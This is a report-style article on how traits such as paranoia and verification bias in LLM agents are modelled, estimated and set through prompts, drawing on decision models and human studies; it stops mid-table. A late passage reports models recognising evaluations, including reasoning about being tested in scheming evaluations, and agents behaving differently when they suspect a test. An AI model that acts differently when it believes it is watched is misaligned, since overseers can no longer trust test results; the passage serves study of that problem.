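# Latent cognitive parameters in LLM agents: how traits such as paranoia and verification bias are specified and estimated

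## What does it mean to say that an LLM agent has a latent parameter?

A latent cognitive parameter is a number that researchers infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. They hope that a single value will explain many choices. Psychologists use such numbers to describe extraversion in people, and economists use them to describe loss aversion. Researchers now describe agents built on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the same way. Such a description might include paranoia (roughly, excessive suspicion) and verification bias (roughly, too much or too little checking).

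Suppose two agents that handle payments for a company receive the same message from a colleague, saying that a supplier has changed banks and today's invoice should be paid to the new account. One agent pays immediately. The other pays only after looking up the supplier's record, searching the mailbox for earlier invoices and writing back to ask whether the colleague sent the message. We could call the second agent more suspicious and put a number on the difference, but whether that number means anything depends on how both agents handle other messages and on what else differs between them.

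### Agents, contexts and probabilities

Given a text, called its context, an LLM computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological testing to LLMs, expresses this probability as a function of the context and the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the context and repeats the process.

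A developer turns the model into an agent by adding ordinary code that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness builds the prompt, calls the model, carries out any tool call the model has written and puts the result back into the context. It repeats this cycle without a person directing each step. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by messages, tool results and the model's own earlier output. A persona prompt is text that tells the model what character or trait to show, such as "you are a wary auditor". It doesn't change the weights, but it can still change how the agent acts considerably.

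An agent's memory of a colleague is usually also text. In an experiment in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents solved puzzles with partners and could check on them at a cost. A variant with the same prompt as the others but no summary of earlier games checked far more often.

An action such as a payment is a string of tokens, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that end in the same tool call. The same agent, given the same message, might therefore pay at once in 70 runs out of 100 and check first in the other 30. A developer can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but a small change of wording may still change the agent's choice, so its actions vary again once a researcher varies the wording. The example above includes only one run of each payment agent, which is very little evidence.

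The parameter enters as a short description of this distribution:

P(action | history; θ)

The history is what has happened in the task so far, including the messages, the tool results and the agent's own earlier steps. θ (theta) stands for one number or a few, say one for suspicion and one for checking, that replace a much longer description. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) write an LLM's decision as a function of the information it has, the prompt, the sampling temperature and the model, and then assume that the prompt induces θ and θ determines the decision. If this strong assumption holds, the exact words of the persona prompt add little to predicting the decision once the history and θ are known.

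θ is also easy to confuse with a model's weights and its sampling temperature. Ye and colleagues use the same letter for the weights. Training sets a model's billions of weights, while a researcher estimates the handful of components in a behavioural θ from the agent's choices. Sampling temperature controls how readily the program picks less probable tokens, so raising it makes rare actions more common, whether they are trusting or hostile. Temperature can still contaminate an estimate of θ. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) note in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* that it has shifted models' average scores on some traits.

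A written instruction is not a parameter either, though it may cause one to move. Yee and Koh told some agents that they were investors who find losses particularly painful. The text held no number. From the agents' choices the authors then recovered a loss aversion of up to 3.00, against baseline values between 1.12 and 1.90 and a human benchmark of about 2.25. (This is a two-author preprint, on models that newer ones have since replaced.)

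θ also differs from a benchmark score. Ye and colleagues point out that a benchmark usually averages accuracy over many tasks to rank models, whereas a psychological test starts from a defined trait that is assumed to cause the answers. More suspicion, unlike more accuracy, is an improvement only up to the level the evidence warrants.

### Latent variables in psychology and economics

The broadest definition of a latent variable comes from Bollen, who reviewed how the term is used in psychology and social science. Under this definition, quoted in *Conceptual definitions of latent variables*, a variable is latent if its value is missing for at least some observations in a sample. Most psychologists use a stronger definition. Peereboom and colleagues describe a latent variable as a trait that can be measured only through the behaviours it supposedly causes.

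Economists infer a person's loss aversion from choices such as whether to accept a coin toss that loses $100 on tails and pays some prize on heads. In a simplified version of the theory, someone who weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains should accept once the prize exceeds λ times $100. If they refuse at $220 and accept at $230, their λ is between 2.2 and 2.3. Economists don't observe λ directly; they find the value that fits the choices. That value should also help predict other decisions, such as whether the person keeps shares that have lost money.

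The trouble starts with the second decision, because one kind of behaviour isn't enough to tell its possible causes apart. Yee and Koh observe that what people do with losing shares can reflect loss aversion, a distorted sense of probabilities, or a habit of looking at each share in isolation. Similarly, the careful payment agent might have made its three checks because it distrusted the colleague, because the invoice was large, or because looking things up carries no penalty.

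Attributing a latent parameter to an LLM agent is justified only if a value estimated in one setting predicts behaviour in another. Two of Yee and Koh's conditions for a valid parameter reflect this requirement. Repeated measurements under the same profile must agree, and estimates from different experiments must be related as theory predicts. An estimate alone is not evidence of a latent parameter, because an LLM will always produce some answer and a researcher can always average the answers.

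Peereboom and colleagues found that this can fail badly. They gave two personality questionnaires to 401 people, of whom 365 remained after quality checks, and collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models. They then applied factor analysis, a method that looks for common causes behind answers that rise and fall together. On a questionnaire about dark traits such as sadism, the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not rise and fall together enough for the method to apply. A later version of GPT-4 varied so little in its answers to some questions that the researchers had to leave it out. On the general personality questionnaire, the expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately, and the fitting procedure failed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Average "psychopathy" scores could still have been calculated despite these problems. Those models are old, and newer ones may do better, but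 that would have to be shown.

An LLM agent's questionnaire results may depend on its system prompt, a difficulty with no close counterpart in people. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites a warning against generalising such results beyond the prompt that produced them, but it also cites work in which prompt-induced personalities carried over to new tasks. Transfer therefore seems to need testing each time.

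### Three claims about θ

"This agent has a paranoia of 0.7" can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Saying that an LLM agent has a latent parameter with a value of, for example, 0.7 can mean that this value summarises the agent's behaviour, in that a model of the agent can use it to predict what the agent does over some range of situations. Ye and colleagues take this modest position. They use "psychological construct" to mean a systematic pattern in an LLM's responses, without claiming that a genuine mental state underlies it.

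Saying that an LLM agent has a latent parameter can also mean that a designer chose a value for it, for example by writing "your suspicion level is 0.7 out of 1" into the system prompt. But designers directly choose only a text or a training procedure, so whether the agent's behavior matches the value has to be measured. An agent whose prompt says 0.7 may act exactly like one whose prompt says 0.3.

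The most ambitious reading is that some of the intermediate values the network computes while processing the text represent the parameter and drive the agent's choices. Showing this requires evidence from the model's internals, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

In practice, either claim can be true without the other. Suppose the careful payment agent's system prompt contains the rule "confirm every change of bank details in three ways". The designer has set the agent's conduct, and it appears very suspicious of changes to bank details. But it may accept an odd claim about a delivery date without question, and a general suspicion parameter would then be a poor summary of its behavior. Conversely, an agent that nobody configured for caution may turn out to be consistently wary across many kinds of tasks, so the parameter would summarize its behavior well even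 though nobody set it.

A latent parameter that only summarizes an agent's behavior may not explain it. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that the models of modern test theory make consistent sense only if the latent variable is taken to be real. If they are right, a researcher cannot consistently fit such a model while declining to claim that the variable is real. This hardly matters for predicting what an agent will do next, but it matters a great deal for claiming that the agent checked *because* it was paranoid.

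The same authors add a restriction. A model of differences between people can support the claim that differences in a trait cause differences in test scores, but it does not support the same causal claim about one person. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) returns to this point in reply to Weinberger, who had argued that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within the individual. Similarly, a suspicion score obtained by comparing thirty LLMs may account for why they differ without explaining why one of them refused a payment. LLM researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can run one agent hundreds of times from the same starting point and change one thing. Even so, Peereboom and colleagues consider it unsettled whether an LLM resembles one person or the population whose writing it learned from.

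### Paranoia and verification bias

Neither word has a standard definition for LLM agents, so both need one here.

Paranoia here means suspicion beyond what the evidence supports, not a clinical diagnosis. An agent that screens an inbox full of fraud and expects fraud is not paranoid in this sense. An agent can become paranoid in two ways. It may start with a high threat prior, which is the probability it gives, before it has any evidence, to another party being hostile or a claim being false. Or it may start with a sensible prior but give too little weight to reassuring evidence. The two cases look alike at first, but a long run of honest dealings should make an agent with only a high prior less suspicious, while an agent that discounts reassurance stays wary for much longer.

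Verification bias is a tendency to check more or less than is warranted given the agent's own beliefs, the stakes and the resources a check uses. It differs from the checking rate, which is the observed share of occasions on which an agent verifies before it acts. An agent that checks every time may have no bias if checks use no resources and mistakes are ruinous. If no result of a check could change the agent's action, the check is useless, and spending resources on it is checking too much.

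Paranoia and verification bias can occur separately. An agent is paranoid but has no verification bias if it wrongly believes half its colleagues are impostors and checks exactly as much as that belief would justify. Verification bias can also occur without paranoia, as when an agent trusts its colleagues but still looks everything up three times, even though this takes significant resources.

Researchers can often observe only an agent's checking and must infer its suspicion from that. *Trust Between AI Agents* treats a drop in costly checking as trust, following experimental economists, who prefer evidence of what people pay for to their answers on a questionnaire. The paper defends this reading against other explanations. An agent that only wanted to save money would check everyone less, but the agents checked particular partners less, in line with those partners' records. Getting better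 at the puzzles would not explain a drop for one partner either. Some models may just be cautious by nature, and comparing how one model treats reliable and unreliable partners addresses this much better than comparing two models, which cannot rule it out.

Outside this report, "verification bias" usually means something else. In the psychology of reasoning, it is a preference for evidence that could confirm a rule over evidence that could refute it. This sense comes from Peter Wason's card task, in which four cards show D, K, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 3 could. Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*,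 pooled four experiments with 128 students and concluded that verification dominated falsification. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the 128 chose correctly, while 46% chose the cards corresponding to D and 3.

Researchers still use the label "verification bias". In *The Brain Structure and Intrinsic Characters of Falsification Thinking*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) screened 276 undergraduates with a version of Wason's task and put the 162 who made the popular wrong choice into a "verification bias group". They also mention the rival name "matching bias", which reflects the view that people simply pick the cards the rule mentions. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* uses a modified version of the task to test LLMs for confirmation bias. Wason's bias concerns which evidence one looks for. An agent that made ten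 checks where one would do, and chose all ten so that they could only confirm what it already believed, would have both Wason's bias and a bias toward checking too much.

In diagnostic medicine, verification bias is a flaw in studies where only some patients receive the reference test that settles whether they are ill, or where different patients receive different reference tests (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of prostate cancer screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 men have cancer, and the blood test flags 60 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 healthy men. It therefore catches 60% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy men. If doctors biopsy every flagged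 man but only one in ten of the rest, they find 64 men with cancer, 60 of them flagged, and 171 healthy men, 81 of them cleared by the blood test. Based on these biopsies alone, the test seems to catch 94% of cancers and clear only 47% of healthy men. The flaw is also called referral, ascertainment or work-up bias (*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*).

Verification bias in this medical sense can also affect research on agents. If a company learns that a message was fraudulent only when its agent checked it, the company's records will give a wrong estimate of how well the agent's suspicions match real fraud, for the same reason as in the biopsy example.

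### Who uses such parameters

Social scientists who use LLM agents as stand-ins for people want to set the agents' traits. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that detailed personas and adjusted model settings may be necessary before agents reproduce human biases such as loss aversion and a preference for the status quo. Yee and Koh fed their estimates into a simulated asset market, where agents that expected recent trends to continue produced short-run price momentum followed by a reversal.

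Testers are more interested in a reliable summary. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes CogBench, a suite of seven psychological experiments with ten measures that its developers ran on 35 models. It also reports that context affects some models' strategic choices more than others'. Despite their doubts, Peereboom and colleagues see a practical use for testers, who could target a single underlying tendency instead of searching blindly if one did lie behind many kinds of harmful output. People who oversee agents at work have a similar need. If an agent has stopped checking one particular partner, an overseer can't tell from the number of checks alone whether it has good reason to or is about to accept that partner's first serious mistake.

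## How can paranoia and verification bias be written as numbers?

A model of the choice to check can separate suspicion from a habit of checking by representing each with its own number and predicting when they will lead to different behaviour. The model here uses invented values for illustration and does not describe a real agent.

### When a check pays

The payment agent has received a message about a supplier's new bank account. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the message is false, L the loss if it acts on a false message, and c the cost of a check, in the same units as L. An agent that pays immediately loses pL on average. If a check always reveals the truth, an agent that checks first loses c whatever it finds. Checking therefore has the lower expected loss when pL is greater than c. If L is 10 and c is 1, this is true when p is greater than 0.1.

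Few agents will switch from never checking to always checking at an exact threshold, so the model predicts a probability:

P(check) = logistic(β(pL − c + b))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability. It gives 50% when x is 0, 73% when x is 1 and 27% when x is −1.

Verification bias is written as b. When b = 1, the agent acts as if every check earned it one unit whatever the result, which here cancels the cost of checking. When b is negative, the agent neglects checks it has good reason to make. Choice consistency is written as β. When β = 0, the agent checks half the time whatever the stakes, and when β is very high, it almost always follows the rule.

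With L = 10, c = 1 and β = 2, a baseline agent (p = 0.05, b = 0) expects to lose 0.5 by paying immediately, which is less than a check costs. It still checks 27% of the time because its choices aren't fully consistent. A suspicious agent (p = 0.15, b = 0) checks 73% of the time. So does a habitual checker (p = 0.05, b = 1), although it is no more suspicious than the baseline agent. The table shows how often each agent would check under other stakes and costs.

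| Agent | L = 10, c = 1 | L = 20, c = 1 | L = 0, c = 1 | L = 10, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (p = 0.05, b = 0) | 27% | 50% | 12% | 5% |
| Suspicious (p = 0.15, b = 0) | 73% | 98% | 12% | 27% |
| Habitual checker (p = 0.05, b = 1) | 73% | 88% | 50% | 27% |

### Why one checking rate is not enough

A checking rate of 73% fits both the suspicious agent and the habitual checker. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether a tester can use the data to distinguish one set of parameter values from another. When L, c and β are known, a single rate fixes only the sum pL + b, which is 1.5 for both agents. Running each agent ten thousand times would measure the 73% very precisely but would not help a tester distinguish them.

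Changing the stakes helps distinguish the two agents, because L multiplies p but not b. Doubling L raises the suspicious agent's checking rate to 98% and the habitual checker's to 88%. Removing the stakes works better, because the suspicious agent then checks 12% of the time, the same as the baseline agent, while the habitual checker checks half the time. Doubling the cost of a check doesn't distinguish them, since both rates drop to 27%.

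The cost matters once β is unknown, as it would be for a real agent. Suppose a tester varies only the stakes. An agent with p = 0.05, b = 2/3 and β = 6 would then check exactly as often as the suspicious agent at every value of L, even though it is a third as suspicious. Doubling c exposes the difference, because the more consistent agent's rate falls below 1% and the suspicious agent's only to 27%. So a tester who wants all three parameters has to vary both L and c. (How to fit them to real choices is a separate matter.)

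Even this isn't enough if the agent estimates the loss differently. An agent that puts p at 0.05 but expects a mistake to lose three times the stated amount behaves exactly like one that puts p at 0.15 and accepts the stated amount. Doubling the stated loss doubles the expected loss for both, so they still behave the same way. A tester could ask the agents for their probabilities, but would then be relying on self-reports.

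The model also leaves out refusal. Suppose that paying a genuine invoice brings a benefit of 5, which the agent loses by refusing. With L = 10 and c = 1, checking is the best option only when p is between 0.1 and 0.8. Above 0.8, the message is so likely to be false that refusing is better than checking. An extremely paranoid agent may therefore check less than a mildly wary one, and a tester who counted only checks would mistake it for a trusting agent.

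### Learning from a partner's record

So far p has been fixed, but an agent that deals with the same partner repeatedly should revise it. Now let p be the probability that the partner is hostile, and treat a message from a hostile partner as false. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the odds of hostility by the probability of the new evidence if the partner is hostile, divided by its probability if the partner is honest. If an honest partner seems honest in a round twice as often as a hostile one does, each such round halves the odds of hostility.

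If the odds start even, p = 0.5. Each honest round halves the odds, so ten rounds divide them by 1,024 and lower p to about 0.001. With L = 10, the expected loss from acting unchecked is then about 0.01, so it isn't worth losing 1 to check.

If the agent gives reassuring evidence only one fifth of its proper weight, each round divides the odds by the fifth root of 2, about 1.15, and ten rounds divide them by 4. This leaves p at 0.20 and the expected loss at 2, so checking is still worthwhile. If b is 0 and β is 2, this agent checks 88% of the time after ten rounds, while an agent that weighs the evidence properly checks 12% of the time.

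A high threat prior can produce less lasting suspicion than a tendency to discount evidence. An agent that begins 99% sure that its partner is hostile but weighs evidence properly reaches p = 0.09 after ten rounds of honest behavior, just below the threshold at which checking is worthwhile. The discounting agent, which began at even odds, needs 16 rounds to get that low. A tester who looked only at the first encounter would misjudge which agent stays suspicious longer.

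An agent becomes paranoid when it discounts reassuring evidence more than alarming evidence. If it gives all evidence one fifth of its weight, it just learns slowly, and is as slow to trust as to take alarm. Suppose a partner's record contains five reassuring rounds and five alarming ones of equal strength. An agent that weights both kinds equally ends where it started, 50% sure that the partner is hostile, while one that gives only the reassuring rounds one fifth of their weight ends up 94% sure.

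An agent that seems to discount honest rounds may also have a good reason. A fraudster may behave well for ten rounds in order to steal in the eleventh. If hostile partners imitate honest ones almost perfectly, an honest round is almost no evidence that a partner is honest, and an agent that knows this will update as little as one that discounts evidence. A researcher can't tell from the agent's choices in those ten rounds whether it weighs evidence badly or believes that hostile partners act honestly at first.

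### Models of human paranoia

Researchers in computational psychiatry fit models of this type to people's choices and ask which parameters go with which symptoms. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) summarizes the field's account of paranoia as "a hyperprior favouring hostile intent attribution". A hyperprior is a general expectation that shapes a person's starting beliefs in particular cases, so this is close to a high threat prior that applies to everyone the person meets. Studies of people suggest that the starting belief is only part of paranoia.

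Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, analysed data from 1,754 people who had filled in a questionnaire about paranoid thoughts and, at least a week later, played a game in which a partner took either half or all of their ten pence. Each participant played six rounds with each of three partners. One partner always took half, one always took everything and one did either with equal probability. After every round, participants rated how much the partner wanted to earn more and how much the partner wanted to harm them.

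The researchers' model describes a person with six numbers. Two set the person's initial belief in a partner's harmful intent and how uncertain that belief is, and two do the same for self-interest. The fifth is a learning rate, which sets how much of what the person learns about one partner carries over to the next. The sixth is uncertainty about the partner's policy, or how loosely the person thinks a partner's actions reflect their character. The model raises the probability of each action to the power of one over this uncertainty. If the uncertainty is 5, an action counts for roughly a fifth as much as it otherwise would. This is the same discount as in the example above, except that it applies to alarming actions too.

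Paranoia was most clearly associated with this policy uncertainty. More paranoid people were also slightly less certain of their initial beliefs, but their learning rates were no different. The authors acknowledge an identifiability problem of their own, because with so few rounds per partner they could not distinguish people whose own ratings were noisy from people who expected their partners to behave erratically.

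In a follow-up study, *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* (Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis, 2022), 693 people played a similar game and did a card task. This time each participant had a single partner in the game, whose behaviour changed after ten of the twenty rounds, from mostly fair to mostly unfair or the reverse. Paranoia was associated with a stronger initial belief in harmful intent (regression coefficient 0.16) and more policy uncertainty (0.17), after adjustment for age, sex and reasoning ability.

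They had expected more paranoid people to be generally rigid. Instead, when a partner's behaviour changed, more paranoid people tended to revise their view of the partner's self-interest but leave their belief in harmful intent mostly unchanged. Someone who thinks "he's only being fair because it suits him" has taken in the new evidence and explained it away. This could be how reassuring evidence loses its weight, and a single discount factor would hide that process.

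Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*, think that paranoia may not begin with beliefs about other people. They had participants choose between three decks of cards that won with different probabilities, for example 90%, 50% and 10%. Once a participant had picked the best deck in nine out of ten consecutive turns, the decks swapped probabilities without warning. They tested 32 people in a laboratory, including psychiatric patients, and 307 online. They also reanalysed data from rats that had repeatedly received methamphetamine, a drug that can cause paranoia in humans.

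After a win, the more paranoid online participants switched decks 12% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. Reed and colleagues explain this with a model with three levels of belief: about the outcome of a turn, about the value of each deck, and about how quickly those values change, which is called volatility. In the laboratory and in the online version that copied its design, more paranoid participants started out expecting more volatility and more readily took a chance loss as a sign that the decks had swapped. The rats showed similar changes after methamphetamine.

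To add expected volatility to the example of the honest partner, suppose an agent weighs all evidence properly but thinks an honest partner has a one in ten chance of turning hostile before each new round, perhaps because a thief could take over the account. Assume also that hostile partners stay hostile. Starting from even odds, ten honest rounds leave this agent's p at about 0.20, the same value the discounting agent reached. Ten more honest rounds lower the discounting agent's p to 0.06, but the p of the agent that expects change stays at about 0.20 however long the good record grows, even though this agent has no fixed view that people are hostile.

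The behaviour that the volatility account tries to explain has been found several times. In *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis*, people with higher paranoia switched away from winning options more often, whether the options were decks of cards or potential collaborators. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* also found the link, although paranoia accounted for only about 3% of the variation in switching. In *Relationships between cognitive biases, decision-making, and delusions*, a stronger expectation of volatility predicted higher ratings of paranoia among people with schizophrenia.

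The parameter is less well supported than the behaviour. Reed and colleagues ran a parameter recovery test, in which they simulated choices from known values and then tried to estimate those values from the choices. For the expectation of volatility, the original and recovered values correlated at only 0.19, which is indistinguishable from chance with their sample. The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.31, for the readiness to react to apparent change, which was also the only parameter whose link to paranoia survived all their statistical controls. In 2022, Barnby and colleagues found that paranoia was no longer linked to switching after wins across the whole card task once they adjusted for factors such as reasoning ability. The link remained only after the decks had changed. They instead linked paranoia to noisier choices, which correspond to a lower β in the checking model.

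A low β makes choices noisier, which can easily look like suspicion. If the baseline agent's β were 0.2 instead of 2, it would check 48% of the time instead of 27%, with no change in its beliefs. Barnby and colleagues write that noisy choices in people may reflect deliberate exploration, randomness or distrust of the experimenters. Reed and colleagues raise the possibility of such distrust in their own card task, which they designed to contain no social threat.

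Human research also has a close parallel to the suspicious agent and the habitual checker. *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating* compares paranoia with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can involve repeated checking. Highly paranoid participants switched away from winning options more than others did. Participants with many obsessive-compulsive symptoms showed a similar but weaker pattern that was not statistically significant. The study attributes the switching to different faults in how the two groups revise their beliefs. Scores for the two sets of symptoms correlated at 0.63, so the groups are hard to tell apart even with questionnaires.

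Beliefs can also fail to affect behaviour. *Self-Reflection Protects Behavior from Volatile Beliefs Linked to Paranoia* makes this claim in its title. The study divided participants in the card task into 99 with high paranoia and 387 with low. If the claim is right, two people with the same expectation of volatility may act quite differently, and a model that infers beliefs directly from choices will miss that their expectations are the same.

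### When suspicion is accurate

The checking model alone doesn't determine whether p = 0.15 is paranoid, because that depends on how many messages are false. If 15% of the messages in an inbox are false, the suspicious agent is correct, and each check uses 1 unit and saves an average of 1.5. If only 5% are false, each check still uses 1 unit but saves an average of 0.5. To measure paranoia, a researcher therefore also needs p*, the probability that the available evidence supports. One natural measure is the agent's odds divided by the odds at p*. This ratio is 1 for an accurate agent and about 3.4 for an agent that gives a probability of 0.15 where 0.05 is right.

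Verification bias already has a baseline, because b measures the departure from pL − c. But that baseline is only as accurate as the tester's figures for L and c. If the tester sets c to 1 for a lookup when its true value for the agent is 0, an unbiased agent will appear to have b = 1.

Studies of people usually lack an external p*. Barnby and colleagues define paranoia as an "unwarranted" belief that others intend harm, yet nobody knows what a partner who kept all the money intended. These studies can still compare people with one another. *Paranoia and the social representation of others* (Raihani and Bell, 2017) did so with 3,229 people in a similar game. Everyone suspected unfair partners of more harmful intent than fair ones, and more paranoid people also suspected *fair* partners more than others did. Because suspicion of a partner who has behaved badly is so common, a tester learns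 more from how an agent treats a partner who has given it no cause for concern.

With LLM agents, a tester can set the share of false messages and calculate p* exactly, provided the agent has some way to learn that share. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, used the same kind of control in a setting without hostility. They asked nine LLMs to judge quantities such as the position of a marker on a line, and used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to its prior expectation and to what it saw. They then blurred the images and scored whether each model relied more on its expectation, as it should. More accurate models mostly scored better. But GPT-5 Mini was perfect or nearly perfect with text and still combined text and images inefficiently, so good results don't guarantee that an agent weighs evidence well.

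A baseline is hardest to set for suspicion of the test itself. An agent that suspects a staged fraud is a test is right, so it would be a mistake to call it paranoid. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of Apollo's test runs for scheming.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from ordinary use, and asked which kind each one was. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

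But this score can't detect excessive suspicion, because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks the transcripts. A model that thought everything was probably a test could still score well if it was even surer about the actual tests. In a separate experiment, six models judged genuine conversations from one another, and about half of their votes were for "evaluation". That share ranged from 41% when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's side to 60% for the Gemini models, a difference Li and colleagues attribute mainly to writing style. Suspicion that varies with an irrelevant cue is a better sign of error than a high level of suspicion. Still, the models were answering a direct question, and an agent processing an invoice may never consider whether it is being tested.

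An agent that recognises a test may also check less. If it thinks there is an even chance that the payment isn't real, and cares only about real losses, the stakes are effectively 5 instead of 10. The suspicious agent's checking rate then falls from 73% to 38%. Its opinion of the message hasn't changed, but a tester who assumed the stakes were 10 would conclude that it was far more trusting than it is. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls awareness of being tested "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", but it also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise did.

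## How is a parameter set through a prompt?

A developer who wants a more suspicious payment agent will probably start by adding a sentence such as "you are very suspicious" to its system prompt. This doesn't set the agent's parameters directly, and how far it shifts them depends on the model. Other methods give more control, because someone measures the agent and corrects it, or because a program outside the model stores the parameter's value.

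### Adjectives and numbers

Suppose the developer writes six prompts, from "paranoia 1 of 6" to "paranoia 6 of 6". The numbers are evenly spaced, but the scale has no unit. The prompt doesn't specify whether an agent at 6 should believe that every message is false or just be wary of messages. The model has to infer what the rating means from patterns in its training text, and two models may interpret it differently. Words such as "very" and "moderately" have the same problem.

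Behaviour could change unevenly even if each successive prompt raised p, the estimated probability of a false message, by the same amount. In the checking model with L = 10, c = 1, β = 2 and b = 0, six prompts that set p to 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 make the agent check 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% of the time. The first step adds 23 percentage points and the last adds 3. If the loss L is 20 instead, the agent checks 50% of the time at the lowest setting and 98% at the third, so the top three settings barely change how often it checks.

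*CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) tested verbal scales on four small open-weight models. The instructions ranged from "no authority bias" to "extreme authority bias", with similar scales for three other biases. On a scale from 0 to 4, the most and least biased behaviour differed by less than 0.26 on average. In the tests of framing (the effect of describing the same facts as a gain or a loss), the bias fell and then rose again along the verbal scale.

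Many researchers write a biography instead and expect the trait to follow from it. Liu and colleagues gave one agent the biography of a pharmacy shopkeeper, gave a second the same biography with only the occupation changed to economics professor, and gave a third no biography. Based on research on people, they expected the economist to be less susceptible to framing. They collected 150 answers per agent from each of four models, and only GPT-4o Mini behaved as expected. With DeepSeek-v3, the economist was more susceptible than the shopkeeper.

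A model may also describe itself as the prompt specifies without changing how it acts. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) compared 473 people with LLM personas whose prompts stated a level for each of several traits. One was cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first intuition, on a scale from 0 to 4. Psychologists test it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, such as how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people answer 27, although a hole contains no dirt. A persona with a low level should make such mistakes more often.

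Weatherhead and colleagues carried out seven runs on four models, with 471 personas in each. On questionnaires about personality and enjoyment of thinking, the assigned levels accounted for 74% to 96% of the variation in the answers. But in all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona, including those at level 0, solved all eight puzzles.

The other three models did make the tempting mistakes, but their personas tended to solve either nearly all the puzzles or very few. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern of mistakes, but 20% of its personas solved two or three of the four puzzles in an established test, compared with 73% of people. Scores on this test and a new one correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 across personas, compared with 0.36 across people. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that the stated level affects how the models answer such puzzles in general, whereas a person's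 mistakes depend more on the particular puzzle.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every puzzle whether the prompt gave the levels as numbers or in words, although numbers brought its questionnaire answers closer to those of people. It made tempting mistakes only when the prompt explained that plausible wrong answers were the correct way to play the role, and then in 10.2% of answers. With 150 personas, Claude Fable 5 made such mistakes in 36% of its answers, while GPT-5.6 Sol made one in 2,400 answers. Claude Sonnet 5 made them in 17% of answers when it could reason first and in 2% when it couldn't, so reasoning may help a model play a role.

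The study also has some evidence about checking. People and personas wrote down what they would do about a restaurant with conflicting reviews and a medicine that social media had called into question. In all seven runs, personas with a higher reflection level were more likely to plan to consult regulators or official guidance, as more reflective people are. But the personas consulted such sources far more often than people to begin with. In five runs, a higher level also made them less likely to ask friends or family about the medicine, while more reflective people are more likely to ask. The prompt therefore moved checking, but from a different starting point and partly in the wrong direction. (These were written plans, which three LLMs classified by majority vote, and not actions.)

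### Calibration in a closed loop

If the effect of a prompt is hard to predict, a researcher can measure and correct it. CoBRA, a toolkit by Liu and colleagues, does this for four biases. The researcher chooses a target, such as a framing effect of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. CoBRA then tests and adjusts the agent in a closed loop until its score matches the target.

The score is called the Cognitive Bias Index. Each test question has five possible answers, worth from 4 points for the most biased to 0 for the least. The program takes the probability that the model gives to each answer and calculates the expected score. In an example from the paper, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, so the expected score is

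4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.05 = 2.95

A second version of the question gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and a score of 3.00. The index is the average of the two versions' scores, 2.975. The program shuffles the order and labels of the answers in case a model favours the letter A regardless of which answer it labels. When a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, the program asks each question ten times and uses the frequency of each answer instead.

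The questions come from eight classic experiments, two for each bias.

| Bias | Original experiment | What the agent has to decide in CoBRA |
|---|---|---|
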